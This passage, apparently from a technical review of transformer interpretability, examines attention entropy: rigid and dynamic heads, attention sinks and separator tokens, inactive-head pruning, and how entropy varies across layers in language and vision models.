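where N is the number of target tokens, M is the total weight on them, and H is the entropy of that weight after rescaling it to sum to one. Suppose a 100-token text contains ten targets. A head that spreads all its weight evenly over the targets scores 1. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the whole text puts only a tenth of it on the targets and scores 0.1. The score requires knowing in advance which tokens are relevant, which is easy in a counting task but much harder in ordinary text.

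### Rigid and dynamic heads

A head's average entropy doesn't show whether its entropy varies from query to query. In *From Rigid to Dynamic*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted entropy along the input for heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Entropy never rises above 0.00001 nats in what they call rigid heads, but it changes substantially with the query in dynamic heads. For exact attention weights, an entropy of 0.00001 nats would mean that one token receives more than 99.9999% of the weight.

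The two classes don't separate focused heads from broad ones, because any head whose entropy exceeds the threshold even once counts as dynamic. The dynamic class can therefore include both a head whose entropy stays at 4 nats and one whose entropy never exceeds 0.01 nats.

Xu and colleagues also report that a head can be rigid on one input and dynamic on another, so they classify heads separately for each input. Chen and colleagues found heads that stayed focused on all eleven benchmarks. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues' cutoff of 0.06 corresponds to 0.26 to 0.49 nats for their average input lengths, so a head could cross the much lower threshold for rigid heads and still count as focused. They also averaged over 100 inputs per benchmark, which hides variation between inputs.

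The evidence for rigid heads is weaker than the threshold suggests, because the classification uses an approximation of attention. To save computation, Xu and colleagues divide the text into blocks and represent each block by the largest and smallest values of its query and key vectors. They then compute entropy over blocks rather than tokens. This can produce values near zero for heads that don't put all their weight on one token:

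- A head that spreads its weight over many tokens in a single block can have an entropy of zero.
- The printed procedure leaves out the division by the square root of d, which makes the scores about 11 times as large and the weights much more concentrated.
- The procedure combines two sets of weights by taking the larger value for each block, so the result can sum to more than one. If each set puts all its weight on a different block, both blocks get a weight of 1 and the entropy formula gives 0.

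The classification may still help save computation. Xu and colleagues give rigid heads a fixed token budget and give dynamic heads a larger one when their entropy changes sharply. On 16 long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had an average score of 48.91 with this method, 48.32 with an existing method that gives every head the same budget, and 48.94 with full attention. But dynamic heads could receive up to three times the uniform budget, so some of the gain may come from attending to more tokens rather than from choosing the right heads.

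Xu and colleagues don't report which tokens the rigid heads attend to. Chen and colleagues found that the low-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B mostly attended to nearby tokens or to sink tokens, which receive large weights regardless of their content.

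## Attention to first tokens and separators

A head can have low attention entropy because it puts most of its weight on a token relevant to the query, or because it puts most of its weight on a sink token that has little to do with the query. In many trained models, a head's raw entropy often depends more on how much weight goes to the sink than on how the rest is distributed among the other tokens.

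### Separators in BERT

Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base goes to the separator token, [SEP]. Their segments typically had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so even attention would give the separators about 1/64 of the weight. Heads in the earliest layers attend more to the classification token, and heads in the deepest layers attend more to periods and commas.

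Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, when the head's own function doesn't apply. The layer 8 head that links direct objects to their verbs fits this description, because words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Separators probably don't collect a summary of the segment for other heads to read. To do so, a separator would have to attend broadly to the segment, but in the heads that focus on separators, it puts more than 90% of its attention on itself and the other separator.

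They also calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's prediction error. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradient for attention to [SEP] is very small, so small changes in that attention barely affect BERT's predictions. BERT may still need the separators, because a head with no separator to attend to would have to move its weight to words, which could change its output a great deal.

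### How a sink changes the entropy

The first token has a similar role in GPT-2 small. Vig and Belinkov call the attention it receives "null attention", because tokens seem to attend to it by default when nothing else in the sentence is relevant.

Shannon's rule for successive choices gives the effect on entropy. Suppose a query puts a weight of s on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over m other tokens. The choice between the sink and everything else has an entropy of

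h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The choice among the other tokens has an entropy of ln m and a weight of 1 − s, so the total is

H = h(s) + (1 − s) ln m

Near the end of a typical sentence in Vig and Belinkov's study, a query can attend to about 26 tokens besides the first. The table compares a head that spreads the weight not on the first token evenly over those 26 with a head that puts it all on one of them. The sink weight of 0.57 matches GPT-2's average, and 0.97 matches its strongest sinks.

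| Weight on the sink | Entropy, rest spread over 26 tokens | Entropy, rest on one token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 2.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The first head treats all 26 tokens alike in every row, so it is no more selective at an entropy of 0.23 nats than at 3.26 nats. Its effective number of tokens still falls from 26 to 8.0 and then to 1.3.

A sink also hides differences between heads. The entropies of the two heads in the table differ by 3.26 nats without a sink, but by only 0.10 nats when 97% of the weight is on the sink. A moderate sink even raises the entropy of the head that attends to a single token. Comparisons between heads with different sinks can be just as misleading. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 26 tokens has an entropy of 0.65 nats, slightly less than the 0.69 nats of a head that divides its attention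 equally between two relevant words.

### Dropping the sink

When the remaining weights are uneven, ln m in the formula becomes their entropy after rescaling, H′. Solving for it gives

H′ = [H − h(s)] / (1 − s)

This value results from dropping the sink and rescaling the other weights. It is 3.26 nats in all three rows for the broad head and 0 for the other, so it shows the difference between the heads that the sink hid.

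When the sink is strong, H′ describes only a small part of the head's attention and is sensitive to small errors. At s = 0.97, dividing by 0.03 turns an error of 0.01 nats in H into one of 0.33 nats.

The small remaining weights could still be selective. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tests this in models that process images as well as text, by comparing each head's attention to sinks with its attention to the object that a question is about. A head that gives 80% of its image attention to sinks could put the other 20% on that object, which would then get about 50 times the weight it would get from an even spread. In practice, such heads give the object only a tenth of an even share, while heads that give sinks less than half of their image attention give it 10 to 30 times an even share. In these models, then, heads with strong sinks generally do not use their remaining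 weight to locate the object, although they could be selecting something else.

Dropping the first token also works only if the first token is the sink. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, while Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B divide the weight between two sinks. Suppose a head puts 0.45 on each of two sinks and spreads the last 0.10 evenly over 26 other tokens. Its entropy is 3.26 nats if both sinks are dropped, but 1.07 if only the first token is dropped, because the remaining sink makes the head look focused.

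An overlooked sink can distort other attention measures too. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance in several small models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 places back was 87% lower than on a token 5 places back. At 100 places back it was 267% higher, because their sampling method landed on the first token. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

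### Weighting by the size of value vectors

A large attention weight adds little to a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is short. For a given query, a head adds the sum of αᵢf(xᵢ) to the layer's output, where αᵢ is the weight on token i and f(xᵢ) is that token's value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the length of each αᵢf(xᵢ) instead of the weight alone, using BERT-base and the Wikipedia segments from Clark and colleagues' study.

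By this measure, separators contribute little despite their large weights. The rank correlation between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, so the vector tends to be shorter where the weight is larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and close to zero for all other tokens. These results support the no-op explanation and account for the small gradients, since changing the weight on a very short vector hardly changes the output.

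The same lengths, divided by their total, can replace the attention weights in an entropy calculation. Suppose the sink's transformed vector is a tenth as long as each of the other 26 tokens' vectors. For the broad head in the table, when the sink's weight is 0.57, the entropy rises from 2.08 to 3.24 nats, which almost removes the effect of the sink. When the sink's weight is 0.97, the entropy rises only from 0.23 to 1.32 nats, because the sink still accounts for 76% of the total length.

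With this method, nobody has to decide beforehand which tokens are sinks, but it has two weaknesses. It uses only the lengths of the vectors, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions count as large contributions even though they cancel out. It also rescales the lengths to sum to one, so a head with negligible output can have the same entropy as a head with a large output.

### Inactive heads

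Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether attention weights or output size better identifies inactive heads, whose output can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. They compared twelve scores on 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models. The scores include the average weight on the first token, the average entropy, and the average length of a head's output vector. Half of the twelve are versions that divide a head's score by the average for its layer. For each input, they masked the heads that a score flagged as inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

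When heads were selected by their attention weight on the first token, an average of 4.61% could be masked while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, compared with 12.18% using the best of the other scores for each model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to first-token weight, because it sets one fixed score against the best of eleven, chosen on the same test. But a single score, the length of a head's output vector relative to the layer average, was the best of all twelve for 8 of the 14 models. The gap was largest for the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned version, 19.54% of heads could be masked using output length and only 1.46% using first-token weight.

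The threshold for relative output length also needed less adjustment from task to task. To flag 15% of the heads in that OLMo-2 model, the threshold for first-token weight had to be 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on a test of physical common sense. The corresponding thresholds for relative output length were 0.457 and 0.435.

The entropy score flagged heads with low entropy. It wasn't the best score for any of the 14 models, on MMLU or on either of two other benchmarks. It mostly flagged different heads from the first-token score. When each score flagged about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of the low-entropy heads were also among those with the most weight on the first token, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of the other low-entropy heads may attend to the previous token or to a different sink, which also lowers entropy.

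First-token weight is more useful in some models than these averages suggest. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed individual heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head with a strong sink consistently left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, while removing one with a weak sink had more varied effects and sometimes reduced accuracy.

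They then pruned the heads with the strongest sinks, without further training. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B's average score on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 64.9% to 64.3%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.71 to 20.55. An existing method based on weights and activations gave a lower perplexity, 10.75, but also a lower average score, 57.2%. Heads that look redundant on multiple-choice questions can therefore matter for predicting ordinary text.

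A head can be inactive on most inputs and important on a few. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the start-of-text token unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it attends sharply to the apostrophe. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is small by default and large after an apostrophe.

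This head has low entropy in both states, so entropy can't distinguish them. The average weight on the first token would mostly reflect the default state, because apostrophes are rare. To see that such a head does something, researchers have to measure it on inputs that contain its trigger or examine its output for each query.

### Why sinks form

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They found that models which discard old tokens to save memory perform much better if they keep the first few. One explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output.

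Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this explanation by training small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In the standard model, 18.18% of heads did. They then gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, so that attending to it added nothing to the output. The first-token sink disappeared, and 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. The loss was almost the same, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 for the standard model.

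Fixing the extra value vector at a larger size moved the sink back to the first token. This is strong evidence that heads use the sink to avoid changing their output, since the extra key acted as the sink only while its value vector was small.

Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently, also left sinks in only 0.44% of heads. When the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the figure rose to 30.24%. The sum constraint, rather than the exponential in softmax, therefore seems to produce sinks in these models.

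Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated averaging over many layers makes tokens' vectors too similar, which they call over-mixing, and that sinks slow this by letting heads contribute less. To support this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token.

This experiment doesn't fully isolate over-mixing, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. In one of the paper's own models, trained with a start token always in first position, removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 90.84% to 0.05% but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model in that state may spread changes further simply because it no longer works properly.

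Their training experiments avoid this problem. Models trained on longer contexts developed more sinks, and a model trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost none, although all of them reached similar losses. Over-mixing predicts this trend, but so does the simpler explanation, because a head with more irrelevant tokens in its context has more unwanted weight to place elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, since limiting a head's contribution also limits mixing.

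Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the attention sink in GPT-2 small to the vectors that the model adds to tokens to encode their positions. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large entries. In later layers, this gives the first token a key that matches the query bias, a fixed vector that each head adds to all its queries. The first token therefore gets a high score whatever the query is.

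They confirmed this by changing parts of the mechanism and measuring the average weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, for queries in the second half of 40-token inputs:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keeping its position vector | 56.1% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector for position 2 | 1.7% |

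The first token's position vector is essential to the attention sink in GPT-2, but the token's identity makes almost no difference. Many other models must form sinks in another way, because they have neither position vectors nor query biases. In the Llama and Mistral models that Gu and colleagues tested, for example, the sink vanished when the input was a single token repeated many times, because all the copies then have the same internal vectors and none stands out as the first.

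### Sinks in larger models

Sinks are at least as strong in later and larger models as in GPT-2 small. Using the 0.3 threshold and 64-token inputs, Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in 77.00% of heads in GPT2-XL, 92.47% in LLaMA2-7B and 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B. When the input was random tokens, 91.23% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still had a sink.

Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 family. The share of heads above it was 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.49% in the 70-billion model and 78.29% in the 405-billion model. These models differ in depth and number of heads as well as total size, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that, for a fixed total attention capacity, fewer and larger heads produce stronger sinks.

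The sink formula turns these shares into limits on entropy. If a head puts an average of at least 0.8 on the sink and can read at most 1,000 other tokens, its average entropy can't exceed h(0.8) + 0.2 ln 1,000, or 1.88 nats, which is about 6.6 effective tokens. On inputs of that length, more than three quarters of the heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model would therefore look focused, however they distribute their remaining weight.

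First-token measurements can also miss sinks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found essentially no heads in Qwen2.5-7B with an average first-token weight above 0.8 on MMLU, but this model's sink tends to be the second token. In layers that limit each query to a window of recent tokens, Gu and colleagues found that queries attend heavily to the first token while it is within reach. Once it is out of reach, the earliest token still in the window doesn't usually replace it as a sink. A head's entropy could therefore rise when the text is longer than the window, without any change in how the head selects among other tokens.

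### Models designed to avoid sinks

Several newer designs let a head reduce its output without using a real token as a sink. Even in a model with 1 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues' sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07).

Another approach keeps softmax but adds a term to its denominator:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)]

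When all the scores are well below b, the weights sum to almost zero and the head is effectively off. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyze this function in a simplified task where heads have to find one relevant token among noise. They prove that ordinary softmax is generally suboptimal there, because heads that are not needed for a particular input can't switch off, so they add noise to the result.

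A learned sink doesn't always replace the first-token sink completely. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 has a sink parameter to absorb unneeded attention, but its first token can still receive substantial weight. To estimate how inactive a head is in such a model, researchers need to add the weight on the sink parameter to the weight on the first token.

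Gated attention computes the softmax weights as usual, then multiplies the head's output by a factor that depends on the query and is often close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens have no attention sink. The gate can bring a head's output close to zero directly, so the head no longer has to do so by attending to a token with a short value vector.

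With a learned sink, the weights on real tokens no longer sum to one, so the entropy depends on how a paper treats the sink. If the sink takes 0.57 of the attention and the head spreads the rest evenly over 26 tokens, the entropy is 2.08 nats when the sink counts as a token, 3.26 when it is left out and the other weights are rescaled to sum to one, and 1.76 when it is left out without rescaling.

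In a gated model the attention weights sum to one, but their entropy contains no information about the gate, so a head whose gate is almost closed can have any entropy. A gated model can also have higher average entropy than an ordinary one just because it has no sink. A fair comparison requires removing the sink from the ordinary model's weights and measuring the size of the heads' outputs in both models.

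## Entropy from the first layer to the last

Attention entropy changes with depth in different ways in different trained transformers. In several small Qwen and Llama models, attention starts broad, becomes focused within a few layers, broadens again in the middle and ends fairly focused. In OPT-1.3B, a 2022 Meta model, entropy only falls, while in GPT-2 small attention is broad in the last layer. A model's pattern seems to change little from one input to another, so its causes probably lie in the model's design or training, though few comparisons separate the two.

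A profile normally shows the average entropy of each layer's heads, which can hide large differences between them. A layer of 16 heads averages 2 nats whether every head is at 2 nats or eight are at 0 and eight are at 4.

### Three phases in Qwen3 and Llama

Chen and colleagues measured normalised attention entropy at the last token of each input, layer by layer, in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. In all three models, entropy fell sharply in the first layers, rose gradually and then declined through the middle ones, and rose again in the last layers before a final fall. The high starting point is consistent with the heads with broad attention that researchers found in the lower layers of BERT and GPT-2 in 2019.

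The phases appeared on all 11 benchmarks, which include short arithmetic problems, programming tasks and questions about documents of more than 3,000 tokens. Since the model and the measure stayed the same, the type of input seems to matter little for the order of the phases, at least at the end of a prompt, just before the model answers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the profile is intrinsic to the architecture. They base this partly on the two Qwen models, which have similar head maps even though the larger model uses vectors twice as long. Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads rather than the Qwen models' 28 layers of 16, has a different map.

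This evidence doesn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The two Qwen models come from the same developer and series, while Llama comes from another company that used different training data. The three phases also appear in both Qwen and Llama, so they can't result from a particular number of layers and heads.

### One Llama model in three studies

Two other 2026 studies, one by Dangal and Shakya and one by Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, give figures in nats for Llama 3.2 1B. The second, *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, recorded attention while four small models answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All three studies used the same architecture, but not the same trained model or method of measurement.

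| Study | Version | Text | Queries | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Base | Prompts from 11 benchmarks | Last token of the prompt | Normalised |
| Dangal and Shakya | Base | Wikipedia articles, up to 512 tokens | Average over positions | Nats |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | The model's own answers | Latest token at each step | Nats |

Despite these differences, the profiles agree closely. Dangal and Shakya report a minimum of 0.91 nats at layer 3, a peak of 2.25 at layer 8 and a second low of 1.02 at layer 14. Adeseye and colleagues report 1.02, 2.74 and 1.17 for the same layers.

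Values reported by Adeseye and colleagues also match the remaining phases. Entropy drops sharply from 2.79 nats at layer 1 to 1.16 at layer 2. The five layers with the lowest entropy are 3, 2, 14, 13 and 16, and layer 16 has the highest of the five, at 1.38. Layer 15 isn't on the list, so its entropy must be at least 1.38. Entropy therefore rises from layer 14 to layer 15 and doesn't rise again at layer 16, as in the profile from Chen and colleagues.

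The layer numbers probably match too. Adeseye and colleagues list a layer 16 in a 16-layer model, so they count from 1, as Chen and colleagues do. Dangal and Shakya are less consistent. They refer to layer 12 of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, but end their description of OPT's 24 layers at layer 23. For Llama, counting from 1 fits much better, because counting from 0 would put their minimum in the fourth layer, where Adeseye and colleagues found at least 1.38 nats.

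The entropy levels are harder to compare than the shapes. The instruction-tuned model's entropies are 12% to 22% higher at the three shared layers, and the extra training, the text and the choice of queries could each contribute to the difference. Even within the answers, the average entropy over all layers rose from 1.45 nats in the first fifth of an answer to 2.12 nats in the last fifth.

### Models with other profiles

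OPT-1.3B shows none of the three phases. Dangal and Shakya found that its entropy falls steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23, or from about 50 effective tokens to 2.2. It is unclear whether the layers are numbered from 0 or 1, so these could be the second and last layers or the first and second-to-last.

Attention entropy in GPT-2 small rises and falls from layer to layer and ends at 2.32 nats, or about 10 effective tokens. Dangal and Shakya suggest that this broad attention in the last layer may explain why, in their tests, commas inserted at clause boundaries harmed GPT-2's predictions less than random words inserted elsewhere. But commas also did less harm in OPT at most of the distances they tested, and OPT's late layers have focused attention, so the effect doesn't require a broad last layer.

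Adeseye and colleagues found further variety in their four models. The table gives each model's extreme layers, with entropy in nats.

| Model | Layers | Broadest layer | Most focused layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1 (2.79) | 3 (1.02) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2 (3.15) | 25 (0.84) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 9 (3.05) | 18 (1.31) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 8 (2.45) | 1 (1.20) |

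The DeepSeek model is the clearest exception to the sharp early fall, because its first layer has its lowest entropy. It is an earlier Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger model R1. It has as many layers as Qwen3-1.7B, which is broadest at layer 2, so depth alone doesn't determine where a model's attention is broad. The DeepSeek model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 26 tokens against 431 for Qwen3-1.7B. Short texts lower the maximum entropy equally for every layer, so they can't by themselves explain why the first layer has the lowest value.

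BERT has a different entropy profile on arithmetic than on language. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base on ListOps, which consists of nested problems such as finding the largest number in a list where one item is itself the smallest number of another list. Entropy was lowest in layers 6 to 11, especially layers 6 and 10, and attention in the last layer was broad.

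The two most focused layers are 6 and 10. In layer 6, numbers attend mainly to the operator of their own list, such as MAX or MIN. In layer 10, the tokens that receive the most attention are often the answers to the inner lists. The entropy results come from only two short problems and one long one, so they may not reflect how BERT handles ListOps in general.

Ballout and colleagues then trained only one layer at a time, along with small normalisation parameters throughout the network. On an easier version of ListOps, accuracy was 86.1% when they trained layer 10, 80.8% when they trained layer 12, and 95.1% when they trained the whole model. They take this as support for their analysis. But they compared only layers 10 and 12, and a change in layer 10 can also benefit from the two layers after it. Training layer 6, or one of the broad early layers, would have better tested whether low entropy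 identifies the right layer to train.

### Early layers focused, later layers broad?

Most measurements in language models contradict the common summary that early layers are focused and later ones broad. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* states that summary as a finding of empirical studies but names none at that point. OPT has the opposite profile, Qwen3-1.7B is broadest at layer 2 and most focused at layer 25, and Llama 3.2 1B has its highest entropy in its first layer. In Pythia-12B, Liu and colleagues found extremely focused heads in the later layers.

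The summary partly fits some models. The DeepSeek model's first layer is its most focused, although its broadest is layer 8 of 28. GPT-2 and BERT have broad last layers, but they also have many broad heads near the input.

Confusing local attention with focused attention may make the summary seem more plausible than it is. The same monograph describes early-layer attention as a bell curve centred on the current token, with a width of σ tokens. The entropy of such a curve is approximately

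H = ln σ + 1.42

For a σ of 1, the entropy is 1.42 nats, or about 4 effective tokens. For a σ of 10, it is 3.72 nats, or about 41. A head with a σ of 10 is still local in a text of several thousand tokens, but broader than the average head in any layer of the four models in the table. Heads in the early layers can therefore attend mostly to nearby tokens and still have high entropy.

### Testing the explanations

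Measurement conventions explain less of the disagreement than they might seem to. If a query can attend to the same tokens in every layer, normalising divides its entropy by the same number, ln n, in each layer, so the shape of its profile doesn't change. The choice between nats and normalised entropy therefore can't explain why entropy falls steadily in OPT but rises and then falls in Llama. The exception is a model in which some layers have a limited window, because n then differs between layers. Dangal and Shakya also used one procedure for OPT, GPT-2 and Llama, and the three profiles still differed.

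The choice of queries could matter more, because a head can behave differently at the end of a prompt than in the middle of a sentence. The agreement between the three Llama studies suggests that this choice doesn't change the main shape in that model. A direct test would measure entropy in the same model on the same texts, once at the last token and once over all tokens.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid becomes another. To isolate the effect of grid size in the training data, they trained one copy of each model on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells and another on larger grids, using the same 123 families of puzzles for both. They then measured entropy on two puzzles, one small and one large, that the models solved only after training on large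 grids.

The two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, one trained on small grids and the other on large ones, had nearly identical entropy profiles. Both started at 4 to 4.4 nats, and their attention became more focused in the final layers. Yet the copy trained on small grids reached only 24.3% accuracy on large grids, while the copy trained on large grids reached 65%.

The results for T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder model, were very different. Nishat and colleagues measured its cross-attention, which the decoder uses to read the encoder's output. After training on small grids, entropy stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the network. After training on large grids, it fell sharply from the middle layers onwards and reached about 1 nat by the end. Training data can therefore change how entropy varies across layers, but two hand-picked puzzles can't establish how often it does. The contrast with Qwen3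 doesn't isolate the effect of architecture either, because the models differ in their original training and the measurements cover different kinds of attention.

Comparisons between Qwen3, Llama, OPT and GPT-2 have the same weakness, since design, size and training data all change together, but they can still rule out simple explanations. GPT-2 and OPT both learn a separate vector for each position, whereas Llama encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. If the method of encoding position determined the entropy profile, GPT-2 and OPT should have similar profiles, but one ends broad and the other focused. Researchers would have to train different designs on the same data to isolate the effect of architecture, and train the same design several times from different random starting values to measure how much the profile varies by chance.

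Sinks are another possible explanation, because a strong sink lowers entropy and all three Llama studies include the first token. In GPT-2, the mechanism that Ran-Milo and colleagues traced needs the first layer's feed-forward network, so it can't operate in the first layer's attention. A sink that forms after the first layer or two would produce a sharp early fall in entropy.

If the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B has no sink, all heads in a layer behave alike, and the entropy among the non-sink tokens stays at 2.79 nats throughout, the sink formula implies that the sink would need 81% of the weight at layer 3 to lower the entropy to 1.02 nats. By layer 8, its share would have to drop to about 19% to raise the entropy back to 2.74 nats. The 81% share is plausible, given how strong sinks are in other Llama models. The drop to 19% is a stricter requirement, and measuring the weight on the first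 token in each layer would test it directly.

The evidence on sinks by layer is suggestive at best. Chen and colleagues link focused heads in layers 4, 25 and 28 of Qwen3-0.6B to sinks, but three selected heads can't show the pattern across all layers. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found that separator tokens receive over half the attention in layers 6 to 10, which are nearly the same layers that are focused on ListOps. Ballout and colleagues removed the special tokens from their attention maps and rescaled the other weights, but they don't state whether they did the same for entropy. If they did, separators can't directly explain the low values.

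### Vision transformers

Work on images provides the clearest evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine the profile. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compares three models that share the ViT-B design but have different training objectives. The first was trained to classify labelled images. Some of its lower-layer heads are very focused and most of its higher-layer heads are broad, so it fits the common summary much better than most language models do. The second, a contrastive model, was trained to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same image, and it has a similar profile. The third was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and it has both focused and broad heads in every layer. These differences must come from training, although training recipes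 can differ in more than the objective.

Later training can largely replace an earlier profile. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) and *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) examine much smaller models first trained to fill in hidden patches, using a method called MAE. After this training, their higher layers had low entropy, unlike the mixed higher layers of the ViT-B model, so this type of objective doesn't always produce the same profile. After further training on labelled images, their attention closely resembled that of a model trained only on labels, except that the middle layers remained more focused. *Teaching Matters* (2022) finds that the middle and final layers of supervised models attend to sparse, repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning, rather than to the main object, so broad attention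 in a classifier's higher layers doesn't necessarily mean that it takes in the whole scene.

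## Specialised heads that survive pruning

A layer's average entropy weights all its heads equally, although a trained model may depend heavily on only a few. Researchers can look for these by removing heads and measuring how much performance falls. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed most of the encoder heads from two translation models with little loss of performance, and found that heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed. Their models are small and old, but later work has also found specialised heads in much larger language models.

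### Relevance and confidence in translation models

Voita and colleagues studied translation from English into Russian, German and French. They trained one model for each language on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a standard set of translation data, and another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs of subtitles. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of eight heads, or 48 in all.

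They scored each head's relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the word that the model ranks first and divides it among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It then works backwards through the network to the heads, keeping the total constant. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' shares, divided by the total for its layer and averaged over the words the model generates. The scores can therefore be used to rank heads within a layer, but not to compare heads in different layers.

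In each layer, a few heads were much more relevant than the rest. In the subtitle model, these were mostly the heads with high confidence, meaning that their largest attention weight was high on average. The clearest exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Voita and colleagues then looked for roles that would explain why some heads were so relevant. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position, either previous or next, at least 90% of the time. In every language pair, all the positional heads had a confidence above 0.8. The study doesn't report entropy, but in a 24-token sentence, about the average length for WMT, a head with a confidence of 0.8 can have an entropy of at most 1.13 nats, or 3.1 effective tokens.

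The previous-token head in *Gated Recurrent Transformers* has an entropy of 0.30 nats and puts 87.8% of its weight on the previous token. If every query gave the previous token exactly 87.8%, the entropy would be at least 0.37 nats. The weight must therefore vary between queries, probably because the head sometimes puts nearly all of it on another token.

Syntactic heads link grammatically related words. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured how often a head's largest weight fell on the related word. They counted a head as syntactic if this accuracy beat, by at least 10%, a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation. The table shows the best head's accuracy and the baseline for English-Russian, in percent.

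| Relation | WMT: best head | WMT: baseline | Subtitles: best head | Subtitles: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to its subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Verb to its object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object to its verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun to its adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for objects but weaker for adjectives, because a head that attends to the adjacent word would find them almost as well. Voita and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that subject heads are more accurate in the subtitle model because subtitles contain more first- and second-person subjects, which affect the form of the Russian verb. The accuracies of these syntactic heads, like that of BERT's direct-object head, don't measure how focused their attention is.

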